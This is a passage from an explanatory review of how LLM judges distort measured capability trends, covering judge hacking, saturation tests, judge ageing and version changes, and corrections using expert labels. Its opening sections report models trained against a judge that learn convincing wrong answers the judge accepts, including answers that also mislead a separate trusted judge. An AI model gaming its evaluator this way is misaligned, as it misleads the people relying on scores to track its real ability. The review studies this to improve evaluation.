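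Hacking also went less far against better judges. Wang measured a judge's ability by the probability that it rated a correct answer above a wrong one before training. This correlated at −0.69 with how far hacking eventually went, compared with −0.30 for the gap, but the difference between the two correlations could plausibly be zero. The two measures are also closely tied, because only two models were trained and the gap is the judge's ability minus a fixed amount for each model.

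The twelve combinations of judge and model are too few to separate the two explanations, especially since many share a judge or a model. They also don't cover the most important case for a frozen judge, in which the model becomes clearly stronger than its judge. Only one judge was smaller than the model in training, and it solved the problems about as well as that model did. Across families, judges of similar size didn't hold up equally well, since OLMo 2 7B was fooled much more than Qwen2.5-7B.

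All of these models are tiny by the standards of 2026, and the judges could not reason before answering. The result shows that judge hacking can occur with fluent, ordinary-looking answers, but not how often it would occur in leading models. Wang was the only author, and Claude Opus 5.5 ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under his direction, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

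### What a different judge can reveal

Training against a judge steepens the measured trend when only the newer models had that training. Suppose an older model has a true score of 40%, and the judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and 25% of its wrong ones. Its measured score is 51%. A newer model has a true score of 45%, and the judge still accepts 90% of its correct answers, but after training against this judge, 60% of its wrong answers are accepted too. Its measured score is 73.5%, so a true gain of 5 points is measured as 22.5 points.

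The same problem can arise if the developer trained against a different but similar judge, since similar judges tend to accept the same mistakes. An unrelated judge can reveal the problem if it still catches those mistakes. In the example, a second judge that rejects 75% of both models' wrong answers would measure a gain of about 3 points, slightly less than the real one. If some of the newer model's tricks also work on the second judge, so that it rejects only 65% of that model's wrong answers, it would measure a gain of almost 9 points. Comparing the two judges would then reveal part of the inflation, but the second judge would still overstate the gain.

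Wang tested this by having Llama 3.2 3B grade wrong answers that the Qwen judges had accepted. Llama accepted few of the answers that had passed the weakest Qwen judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B. It accepted some of those that had passed the two stronger Qwen judges, although some of the apparent mistakes for Qwen2.5-7B were correct answers that Wang's program had misread. A second judge may therefore be least useful when the first is good, because other judges also miss the mistakes that a good judge misses.

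Wang cites two other experiments with similar results. In one, by Zhou (2026), judges from other model families also accepted mistakes that a model had learned through self-play. In the other, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against reasoning judges scored well with a separate, trusted judge, partly because they had learned to write answers that misled it too. Scoring with the trusted judge instead of the training judge would have made the whole gain look real.

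## Tests of judges on successive generations of models

Most of the evidence so far shows how a judge treats several models at one moment, so the judge's effect on a trend has to be calculated. A more direct test is to have older models judge newer ones, then compare the progress implied by their judgments with progress on problems that have known answers. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a team from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other research institutes ran this test on models released up to early 2026.

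### Estimating ability from solved problems

The team tested whether a benchmark is still useful once it is saturated, meaning that the best models solve nearly all of it and their scores no longer differ. They grouped models by half-year of release, with 2023 as a single group. They estimated the abilities of the eight models in one group by using the seven or eight models in the previous group as references with known abilities. A problem counted as saturated if the three strongest references all solved it. The judge saw only transcripts of correct solutions to saturated problems, including the model's visible reasoning and any tool use.

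The team measured true ability on the remaining, harder problems with item response theory, which uses the record of which models solved which problems to estimate every model's ability and every problem's difficulty together. Apart from guessing, a model whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and the chance rises with the model's ability. On the resulting mathematics scale, the scores are −1.85 for GPT-4, −0.73 for DeepSeek-V3 from late 2024 and 1.64 for Kimi K2 Thinking from late 2025.

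The judge was always one of the three strongest references. It read two correct solutions to the same problem and had to say which came from the more capable model, and it saw each pair in both orders. Some pairs matched a new model with a reference, and others matched two references. Because the references' abilities were known, the second kind showed how strongly the judge reacted to a difference in ability:

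log-odds of picking a model = sensitivity × (its ability − the other model's ability)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.5 prefers a new model to a reference 73% of the time (a log-odds of 1), the new model is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 units more able than the reference. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.25 would prefer the new model only 62% of the time (a log-odds of 0.5), but dividing by 0.25 would still give 2 units. Unlike an ordinary leaderboard built on judges' verdicts, this calibration removes the compression that a judge's constant errors cause.

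### Judging one half-year ahead

For the 16 models of late 2025 and early 2026, pairwise judging had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for the baseline, which gave every new model the average ability of the references. The typical errors were about 0.5 and 1.2 in ability units. The table shows the squared errors by subject, along with those for absolute scoring on a scale from 1 to 10.

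| Subject | Baseline | Absolute scoring | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 1.48 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging had the lowest error in every subject, but its advantage over the baseline was statistically clear only in coding and cybersecurity. The baseline is also easy to beat, because it amounts to assuming no improvement in six months.

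Squared errors have no sign, so these figures do not directly show whether judges understated or overstated progress. They do limit the bias, because the average error of a group of estimates can't be larger than the square root of their average squared error. For coding in early 2026, the average squared error was 0.11, so the judge placed the new models at most 0.33 units too low or too high on average. Average coding ability had risen by about 1.0 units on the study's overall scale since the previous half-year, so the judge's estimate of the gain was off by at most roughly a third, much better than most of the uncalibrated judges in earlier sections.

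The error also did not grow as new models moved further ahead of the strongest reference. For each extra unit of ability, the squared error changed by between −0.12 and 0.10, depending on the subject, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. This is good evidence against the claim that a judge can't credit models better than itself. But the judge was comparing solutions to problems that it could usually solve too, so the reversed rankings of Proposition 1, which depend on the judge getting answers wrong, were very unlikely to arise.

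The method worked for closed models as well as open ones. The team tested it on coding transcripts from six closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, with the reasoning hidden, and pairwise judging beat the baseline for all six.

On a physics question about the possible energies of a simple quantum system, both gpt-oss-20b and the much stronger GLM-5.2 chose the right option. The judge, Kimi K2 Thinking, was therefore responding to their explanations when it compared them. gpt-oss-20b recalled a standard result in a few lines, while GLM-5.2 derived it. The judge picked GLM-5.2 whichever answer came first, although it gave each answer 6 out of 10 when it rated them separately.

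GLM-5.2's derivation mistakenly gave the sum of the squares of two numbers as 1. The numbers are +1 and −1, so the sum is 2. None of the four verdicts mentioned this error. The judge was right about which model was more capable, but it relied on the presence of a derivation rather than its correctness. A developer could exploit such a judge by training a model to write out more derivations without making it any better at physics.

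### The first reasoning models

The team repeated the test for earlier half-years in science and mathematics, where enough data existed. The table shows the squared errors.

| New models from | Science, baseline | Science, judging | Mathematics, baseline | Mathematics, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 1.65 | 0.11 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Late 2024 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Early 2025 | 1.16 | 0.65 | 3.41 | 3.97 |
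| Late 2025 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 2.23 | 0.27 |
| Early 2026 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

Judging did no better than the baseline in four of the ten cases. In two of those four, its error matched the baseline's to two decimal places, possibly because the method falls back on the baseline when a judge can't tell the references apart.

The worst failure was in mathematics in early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared in the data. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and they were far better at mathematics than their predecessors. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, placed the five reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low, with a squared error of 6.20. Its squared error was only 0.24 for the three non-reasoning models from the same half-year.

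An error of that size means the judge missed the whole advance. The baseline's squared errors for all eight models add up to about 27. Even if all of that came from the five reasoning models, their average squared error would be 5.5, less than the judge's 6.20. The judge must therefore have rated the reasoning models slightly lower, on average, than the previous half-year's models. A chart based on its verdicts would have shown a sharp rise in mathematical ability as a small decline.

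The length of the reasoning explains at most some of this. When the team removed the reasoning from the transcripts, the squared error fell from 6.20 to 3.37, though with so few models the fall could be due to chance. The team suggests that the new models had changed the relation between how a solution looks and how capable the model that wrote it is. Averaging the estimates of three judges reduced the error for all eight models from 3.97 to 2.75, which is better than the baseline but still poor.

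For the models of late 2025, the mathematics judge (DeepSeek-R1) and five of the eight references were themselves reasoning models, and the error dropped to 0.27. So the judge failed just when models began to work in a new way, which is when a measure of progress is most useful.

### What the saturation test leaves out

Because the judge never saw a wrong answer, the test cannot measure how often judges overstate progress by accepting convincing mistakes. In ordinary judging, a large share of errors come from accepting wrong answers, and judges catch fewer wrong answers as generators get stronger.

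The other big difference from everyday use is that the team could calibrate the judge, because they knew how the references had done on harder problems with answer keys. Essays and business plans have no such key. The judge also had to decide which model was more capable, whereas in most benchmarks it picks the better answer.

Although the judge saw only correct answers, it still saw a different selection of transcripts for each model, because weaker models failed some of the problems that the three strongest references had solved. The team therefore repeated the analysis using only problems that all 16 reference and new models in a test had solved. Across all four subjects, judging's error rose from 19% to 49% of the baseline's error. It was still only 19% in coding, but it was 81% in mathematics and 118% in science, so judging no longer had a clear advantage in those two subjects. The team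 notes that science transcripts are often short, while two models that complete the same coding task can go about it very differently.

More data would not necessarily help either. For mathematics in early 2026, the estimates got worse as the judge compared more problems, which suggests that the judge was making a systematic error.

### How judges age

All these tests covered a gap of half a year, but a frozen judge may stay in use for years. The team tried longer gaps in science, estimating the early 2026 models with progressively older judges and references. The squared error was 0.25 with judges and references from late 2025, 0.47 with those from early 2025 and 10.39 with those from 2023. Assuming no progress since late 2025 gave an error of 0.45, slightly better than using judges and references from early 2025.

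Judges seem to have trouble with unfamiliar models in general, including weaker ones, so superior work does not seem to be the main cause of their errors. With references from late 2024 or early 2025, the error was 0.14 for models one half-year away and 0.59 for models two half-years away, and it did not differ significantly between older and newer models.

Some developers train a smaller model to judge answers, using examples with known verdicts. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well such judges handle answers from later models. They trained each of three models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, by three methods to produce nine judges. The training answers came from older models that solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems. The judges then had to pick the correct answer from pairs of one correct and one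 wrong answer by the same model.

All nine judges were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on answers from stronger, mostly newer generators that solved 42% to 50% of the problems. Part of the drop could be because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot, so Singh and colleagues also trained judges on the stronger generators' answers. These judges were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on the same test, so outdated training data caused at least part of the drop.

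A drop of a few points in a judge's accuracy has a modest effect on a trend if the extra errors are equally likely whichever model gave the better answer. Suppose a newer model truly wins 75% of comparisons. A judge that is right 80% of the time would give it a win rate of 65%, and one that is right 75% of the time would give it 62.5%. The measured Elo lead shrinks from 108 points to 89, but the true lead is 191, so most of the understatement comes from errors the judge was already making before its accuracy dropped. The study can't show whether the extra errors are spread evenly in this way, because both answers in each pair came from the same generation.

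New questions often reduced these judges' accuracy more than new generators did. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judges were less accurate on questions that had not appeared in training, by as much as 10.2 points. Replacing a benchmark's questions while keeping a fine-tuned judge can therefore reduce the judge's accuracy more than keeping the questions and testing newer models.

### Newer judges are not simply better

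Upgrading the judge avoids some of this ageing but changes the scores of unchanged work. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared judges along two upgrade paths, using four datasets with human or known verdicts. One path consisted of four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other of four releases of MiniMax's M2 model.

The only clear improvement came from moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size, which raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading answer pairs, and also helped on votes from Chatbot Arena. Moving from one MiniMax release to the next made no statistically clear difference on any dataset. The largest Qwen3 model was one percentage point less accurate than the smallest on one dataset, and no judge was the most accurate on all four.

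The judges that did better on LLMBar were less biased, but they still showed some bias. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, the smallest Qwen3 changed 32% of its verdicts and MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7%. Harmless padding swayed the smallest Qwen3 in 55% of cases and the MiniMax models in about 13%. Replacing the smallest Qwen3 with MiniMax-M2.7 as the judge would therefore make long-winded models look worse, even if their answers stayed the same.

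These results concern accuracy and bias. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) instead tests the common belief that newer judges score more strictly, by having successive versions of several judges score the same machine-learning research proposals.

- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, by about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread).
- GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, by 0.45 standard deviations on a test set of 48 proposals and 0.73 on a larger collection.
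- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments still differed from one proposal to the next. Mistral Small 3.1 had not done this.

The change from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 matters most for trends because it widened the gap between the scores of good and bad work. Gemma 4 scored the weakest third of the proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 had, and the strongest third 0.43 higher. If early models write work like the weakest third and later models write work like the strongest, replacing Gemma 3 with Gemma 4 as the judge would by itself add 1.23 standard deviations to the measured progress. The wider gap may well be more accurate, since Gemma 4 was also much better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones. But a reader who saw only the scores could not tell whether the additional progress came from a better judge or from better models.

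Essay marking shows the same instability. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges mark essays by Brazilian and American students and compared five pairs of older and newer judge versions. Moving to the newer version shifted the average mark in all five pairs, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A school that switched versions could therefore see its marks drop sharply even if its students wrote as well as before.

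Changing a judge's instructions can have a similar effect. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates a silent change in scoring policy by telling the same judge to reserve the top mark for flawless work. Freezing a judge therefore means keeping both its prompt and its version unchanged.

Benchmark operators who rely on a hosted judge may have to change judges, because the platform can withdraw the model. During Sunkavalli's study, the platform hosting Claude Sonnet 4 classed it as a legacy model and cut off access before it could mark the English essays.

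### A bend that comes from the judge

Suppose four successive generations of a model have true scores of 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% on a benchmark. The first two generations are graded by a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones. The operators then replace it with a judge that accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 85% of wrong ones, which grades the last two. The published curve combines the two judges' scores.

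| Generation | True score | Old judge | New judge | Published curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 55% | 39% | 55% |
| 2 | 40% | 60% | 47% | 60% |
| 3 | 50% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| 4 | 60% | 70% | 63% | 63% |

True progress is steady, but the published curve rises, falls and then rises faster than before. The third generation seems to be a setback only because the new judge rejects mistakes that the old one accepted.

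The operators could score the third generation with both judges and shift the new scores to match, but this would remove the fall and make progress seem to speed up just after the judge changed. The old judge gives the third generation 65% and the new judge gives it 55%, so the operators would add 10 points to every new score. The four scores would then be 55%, 60%, 65% and 73%, with gains of 5, 5 and 8 points. This bend in the curve is harder to spot than the fall was, and someone could easily mistake it for a real acceleration.

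If the operators have kept the first two generations' answers, rescoring them with the new judge makes the line straight again. The scores become 39%, 47%, 55% and 63%, a gain of 8 points per generation, which is still a little below the true gain of 10.

In this example, a formula could have converted the old scores exactly, because each judge treats every generation alike. Real judges are less regular. Zhang and Yang fitted a straight line from old scores to new ones, and it explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. It worked better on average scores for Qwen, but often failed for Gemma, whose new version had moved the scores of weak and strong work in opposite directions. Rescoring avoids the problem that a conversion can't recover the order of two proposals that have switched places.

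*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, lets operators choose among judges by correcting for each judge's leniency. Its judges differ in leniency by up to 1.10 units on its ability scale, about a third of the range of ability among the models. The benchmark's statistical model estimates each judge's leniency along with the models' abilities and subtracts that leniency. With this correction, switching judges biases a model's ability estimate by no more than 0.06 units, compared with up to 0.36 without it. But the correction covers only the five judges in the original analysis, so a new judge would need a fresh calibration.

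### Choosing between a frozen and an upgraded judge

Rescoring is possible only if someone has saved the old outputs, and for pairwise judging the opponents' outputs as well. It can also be expensive for long transcripts. A small check can show whether it is necessary. Sunkavalli found that having both versions mark the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts. Zhang and Yang propose a fuller check of about 200 verdicts before a new judge goes into use:

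- If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the operators should not use it.
- If it changes the order of the work, they should rescore the old outputs or keep the old judge.
- If it only shifts all the scores up or down, they can adjust for the shift.

They chose the thresholds for these decisions after seeing some of their results. The rules then gave sensible diagnoses for two more pairs of judges, but nobody has yet tried them on a working benchmark.

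The new judge must also be able to grade older models' answers, and the evidence that it can is mixed. Judges that Singh and colleagues trained on stronger generators' answers did nearly as well on weaker generators' answers as judges trained on those weaker answers, with results ranging from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better. But in the saturation test, judges did worse on models further away from them in either direction, so a judge from 2026 may misjudge answers from 2023 models.

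Rescoring every generation with the new judge removes the false bend where the judge changed, but the whole curve can still be too steep if the new judge catches a smaller share of mistakes in later generations than in earlier ones.

Scoring all the saved outputs with both the old and new judges shows how much the trend depends on the choice of judge. If both curves bend at the same generation, the change of judge did not cause the bend. The judges can still share an error, as those of late 2024 probably would have when the first reasoning models arrived. Only a comparison with known answers or expert marks can reveal such an error.

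## Correcting judge scores with expert labels

Researchers can estimate whether a judge understates or overstates a trend, and by how much, by having experts label a sample of each model generation's outputs. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* points out that a small set of expert labels gives an imprecise score, while a large set of the judge's verdicts gives a biased one. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two sets.

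### Subtracting the judge's average error

PPI has four steps, which researchers repeat for each generation:

1. The judge scores a large number of outputs.
2. Experts label a small random sample of those outputs.
3. The researchers calculate how much higher the judge's average is than the experts' average on that sample. This excess is an estimate of the level error.
4. They subtract the excess from the judge's average on the remaining outputs.

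Suppose two generations of a model each write 2,000 business reports. A judge marks every report as good or not, and experts label a random 200 from each generation.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score on the other 1,800 reports | 50% | 68% |
| Judge's score on the 200 labelled reports | 51% | 67% |
| Experts' score on the same 200 reports | 41% | 69% |
| Judge's excess | +10 points | −2 points |
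| Corrected score | 40% | 70% |

The raw gain is 18 points and the corrected gain is 30, so this judge understates progress. If the experts had accepted only 53% of the newer model's sample, the excess would have been 14 points and the corrected score 54%. The corrected gain would then have been 14 points, so the same raw scores would have overstated progress.

The correction is uncertain because a different 200 reports would have given a slightly different excess. Suppose the judge wrongly accepted 26 of the older model's labelled reports and wrongly rejected 6, while for the newer model it wrongly accepted 12 and wrongly rejected 16. The 95% margin of error on the corrected gain is then about 8 points. The experts' labels alone would give a gain of 28 points with a margin of about 9, so the judge's thousands of extra verdicts have added little precision.

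A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are poor predictors of the experts' labels. In this example the best weight is about 0.6, which reduces the margin to about 7 points. Dorner and colleagues show that, with the best weight, the corrected score is never less precise than one based on the experts' labels alone.

The experts' sample has to be random. If they label only the reports that look doubtful, the judge's excess on those reports won't match its excess on the rest. Some leaderboards use earlier votes to choose which pair of models to compare next, but most PPI methods assume that the choice doesn't depend on those votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a PPI method for these leaderboards.

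### How many expert labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues worked out the largest share of expert labels a judge can save while keeping the corrected score unbiased. It equals the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts' labels on answers from the model being evaluated. Having the judge score more answers can't raise this limit.

Dorner and colleagues' main result covers a judge that agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model it evaluates is right. The squared correlation is then at most 0.5, so they conclude that the judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half.

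This is because such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the generator. Suppose a generator gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge agrees with the experts on 90 of the 100. At best, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers but also 10 correct ones, so an answer it rejects is as likely to be right as wrong. The squared correlation is then 0.44, so the saving is at most 44%. If the judge instead accepts 5 wrong answers and rejects 5 correct ones, the saving is at most 20%.

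A judge that often agrees with experts doesn't necessarily reduce the number of expert labels needed. Experts accept 90% of the same generator's answers, so a judge that accepted a random 90% would agree with them 82% of the time and report the right average score. But its verdicts would be uncorrelated with the experts' labels, so using them wouldn't reduce the number of labels needed.

The saving also shrinks as generators improve. A judge with a p and q of 90% can save up to 64% of the labels for a generator with a true score of 50%, but only 25% for one with a true score of 95%. A judge therefore often saves the fewest labels for the newest models on a capability curve.

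Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on two benchmarks. On MMLU, using a model as judge could have saved more than half of the labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The possible saving was less than half even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, a somewhat weaker model. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge, the possible saving came close to half for some models but never reached it.

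They also tried replacing Llama 3.1 405B's verdicts on MMLU with the probability it gave to each answer. This saved more labels, but still fewer than half for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge.

As with Proposition 1, tasks that are much easier to judge than to do are an exception. If a judge makes only a fifth as many mistakes as the generator, the theoretical maximum rises to 90%. A judge trained for one task might also exceed the limit if it has enough data.

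### Why each generation needs its own labels

Measuring the judge's excess once and subtracting it from every later score would require fewer expert labels, but it would not change the measured trend. In the earlier illustration of constant errors, a judge gave 48% and 76% to models with true scores of 40% and 80%. Subtracting the 8-point excess on the older model from both scores gives 40% and 68%, so the measured gain is still 28 points, while the true gain is 40.

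Lee and colleagues recommend estimating p and q instead, then solving the measured-score formula for the true score:

true score = (measured score + q − 1) ÷ (p + q − 1)

This turns 48% and 76% back into 40% and 80% for that judge, whose p is 90% and q is 80%. Old expert labels can therefore undo the compression, as long as the judge's error rates have not changed.

If the error rates have changed, the formula can make the estimated trend less accurate. In another illustration, p stayed at 90% while q fell from 68% to 17%, and true scores of 10% and 30% were measured as 38% and 85%. Someone who applied the older model's error rates to the newer one would correct its score from 85% to 92%. The corrected gain would be 82 points, compared with a measured gain of 47 and a true gain of 20.

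Fiedler derives the error that comes from reusing old estimates. For a new model with a true score of b:

error in corrected score = (b × change in p − (1 − b) × change in q) ÷ (old p + old q − 1)

The divisor is small when the judge is weak, so even modest changes in p or q can cause a large error.

This happened in Fiedler's biology comparison, where two judges put Gemma about 12 points behind Qwen instead of 4.8 points ahead. Fiedler estimated p and q from labels on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models. The correction put Gemma further behind, by 33 points with one judge and 22 with the other.

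When each model had its own labels, PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points, roughly three times its true lead. Fiedler split the questions into labelled and unlabelled sets only once, so an unlucky split may explain some of the excess. On mathematics, where the judges were better, PPI++ came within about a point of the true difference.

The formula that Lee and colleagues recommend can give very imprecise estimates even with fresh labels. With separate estimates of p and q for each model, the 95% interval for Gemma's lead in biology ran from −64 to +53 points under one judge, because the formula divided by a number close to zero.

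Lee and colleagues also compared the formula with using the same number of expert labels to score the model directly. Under their condition, if p and q are equal, both must be at least about 85% before the formula can be more precise. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

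### Bounds, weights and rotating judges

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to get more out of a small set of labels by ruling out implausible error rates. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, finds the values of the true score, p and q that best fit the experts' labels and the judge's verdicts, while keeping p and q within bounds derived from the same expert labels. For example, if the judge rejected 18 of the 20 answers that the experts rejected, the method keeps q between about 78% and 94%.

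In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods. Sorting outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating separate error rates for each group lowered the error by up to about 30%, with the largest improvements when labels were scarce. But if the bounds exclude the judge's real error rates, the estimate stays biased no matter how much data researchers add. This could happen if the bounds came from labels on an older generation of models.

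Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, use no expert labels at all. They extend the Bradley–Terry model by giving each judge a discrimination, which measures how strongly its verdicts respond to differences in quality:

log-odds of preferring model A to model B = discrimination × (A's score − B's score)

The method estimates the models' scores and the judges' discriminations together from the verdicts. In one panel of eight judges, Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo had a discrimination of 3.5, while a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 had 0.05. If two models' scores were one unit apart, Kimi would pick the better model 97% of the time and the DeepSeek model would pick it 51% of the time. The DeepSeek model's near-random verdicts therefore barely affect the ranking.

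On Chatbot Arena conversations, the ranking from weighted judges had a correlation of 0.996 with one based on human votes, compared with 0.970 when all ten judges counted equally. Weighting the judges also widened GPT-4's lead over the earlier GPT-3.5 Turbo from 19% to 23% of GPT-4's lead over LLaMA-13B, though the scores are uncertain enough that this could be chance.

Averaging the scores of a panel is a simpler way to use several judges, but it takes many more judgments if every judge scores every output. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) rotates the judges so that each scores an equal share. Lenient and harsh judges then balance out as they would in the full panel, with no more judgments than a single judge would make. With five verdicts per question on MT-Bench, a single judge chose a different best model from the full panel 51% of the time, and rotation reduced this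 to 20%.

The full panel's average may still be far from the truth. The table shows how the study's five judges scored two of the models out of 10.

| Judge | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.02 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.98 | 8.39 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.20 | 6.09 | 2.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.88 | 7.16 | 2.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.68 | 5.99 | 2.69 |
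| Average | 8.75 | 7.13 | 1.62 |

Qwen's own scores tied it for first place, but the panel ranked it last, which Zhu and colleagues consider consistent with self-preference. However, Qwen gave all five models in the study between 7.87 and 8.02, so its failure to tell them apart explains the tie at least as well. Leaving Qwen out of the panel would widen the average gap from 1.62 to 2.03.

### Which errors each method can correct

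PPI and constrained maximum likelihood can correct compression if experts label outputs from every generation, because those labels show the actual gaps between generations. Rotation can't correct it, because the average of several compressed gaps is also compressed.

Judge-aware ranking can reduce the influence of a judge that compresses gaps more than others, but it can't recover the true size of a gap. Doubling every model's score and halving every judge's discrimination would leave the predicted verdicts unchanged, so the verdicts can't show which scale is right. The saturation test used a similar formula but avoided this problem because it had reference models of known ability.

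The same expert labels let PPI correct for kinship and style even if no one identifies the cause. If a judge overrates a newer model by 6 points because the model shares the judge's phrasing, those 6 points appear in the excess and PPI subtracts them. Constrained maximum likelihood can do the same through its estimates of p and q for that model, provided the experts don't also reward the phrasing.

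Rotating judges reduces the bias toward related models but does not remove it. If one of five judges overrates a related model by one point, the panel's average is still a fifth of a point too high. Judge-aware ranking gives each judge a single discrimination parameter for all models, so it cannot represent a judge that is fair to most models but favours related ones. It might give that judge less weight overall, but only if its verdicts conflict with the other judges'.

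Both methods fail when judges share an error. Xu and colleagues caution that discrimination measures how well a judge fits the method's estimated ranking, not whether the judge is correct. If four of five judges reward length, their agreement helps set the ranking, and the one judge that ignores length may look unreliable. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by the whole panel remains in the average. PPI avoids this problem because it compares judges' verdicts with experts' labels rather than with other judges' verdicts.

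### When the expert labels are wrong

PPI and constrained maximum likelihood both reproduce the experts' mistakes. Lee and colleagues treat human labels as the truth, as do Shen and colleagues. If experts reject unfamiliar but excellent work that a judge accepts, either method will lower the judge's accurate score.

Random mistakes by experts shrink the corrected trend just as a judge's mistakes shrink the raw one. If experts mislabel 5% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones, PPI will estimate a true gain of 20 points as 18. Taking the majority label of three such experts would raise this to about 19.7 points, but only if their mistakes are independent.

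A change of experts can also distort the trend. If different panels label the two generations and the newer model's panel accepts 5 percentage points less of the same work, the corrected gain will be 5 points too small. A single panel could avoid this by labelling a shuffled mix of old and new outputs without knowing which model wrote them.
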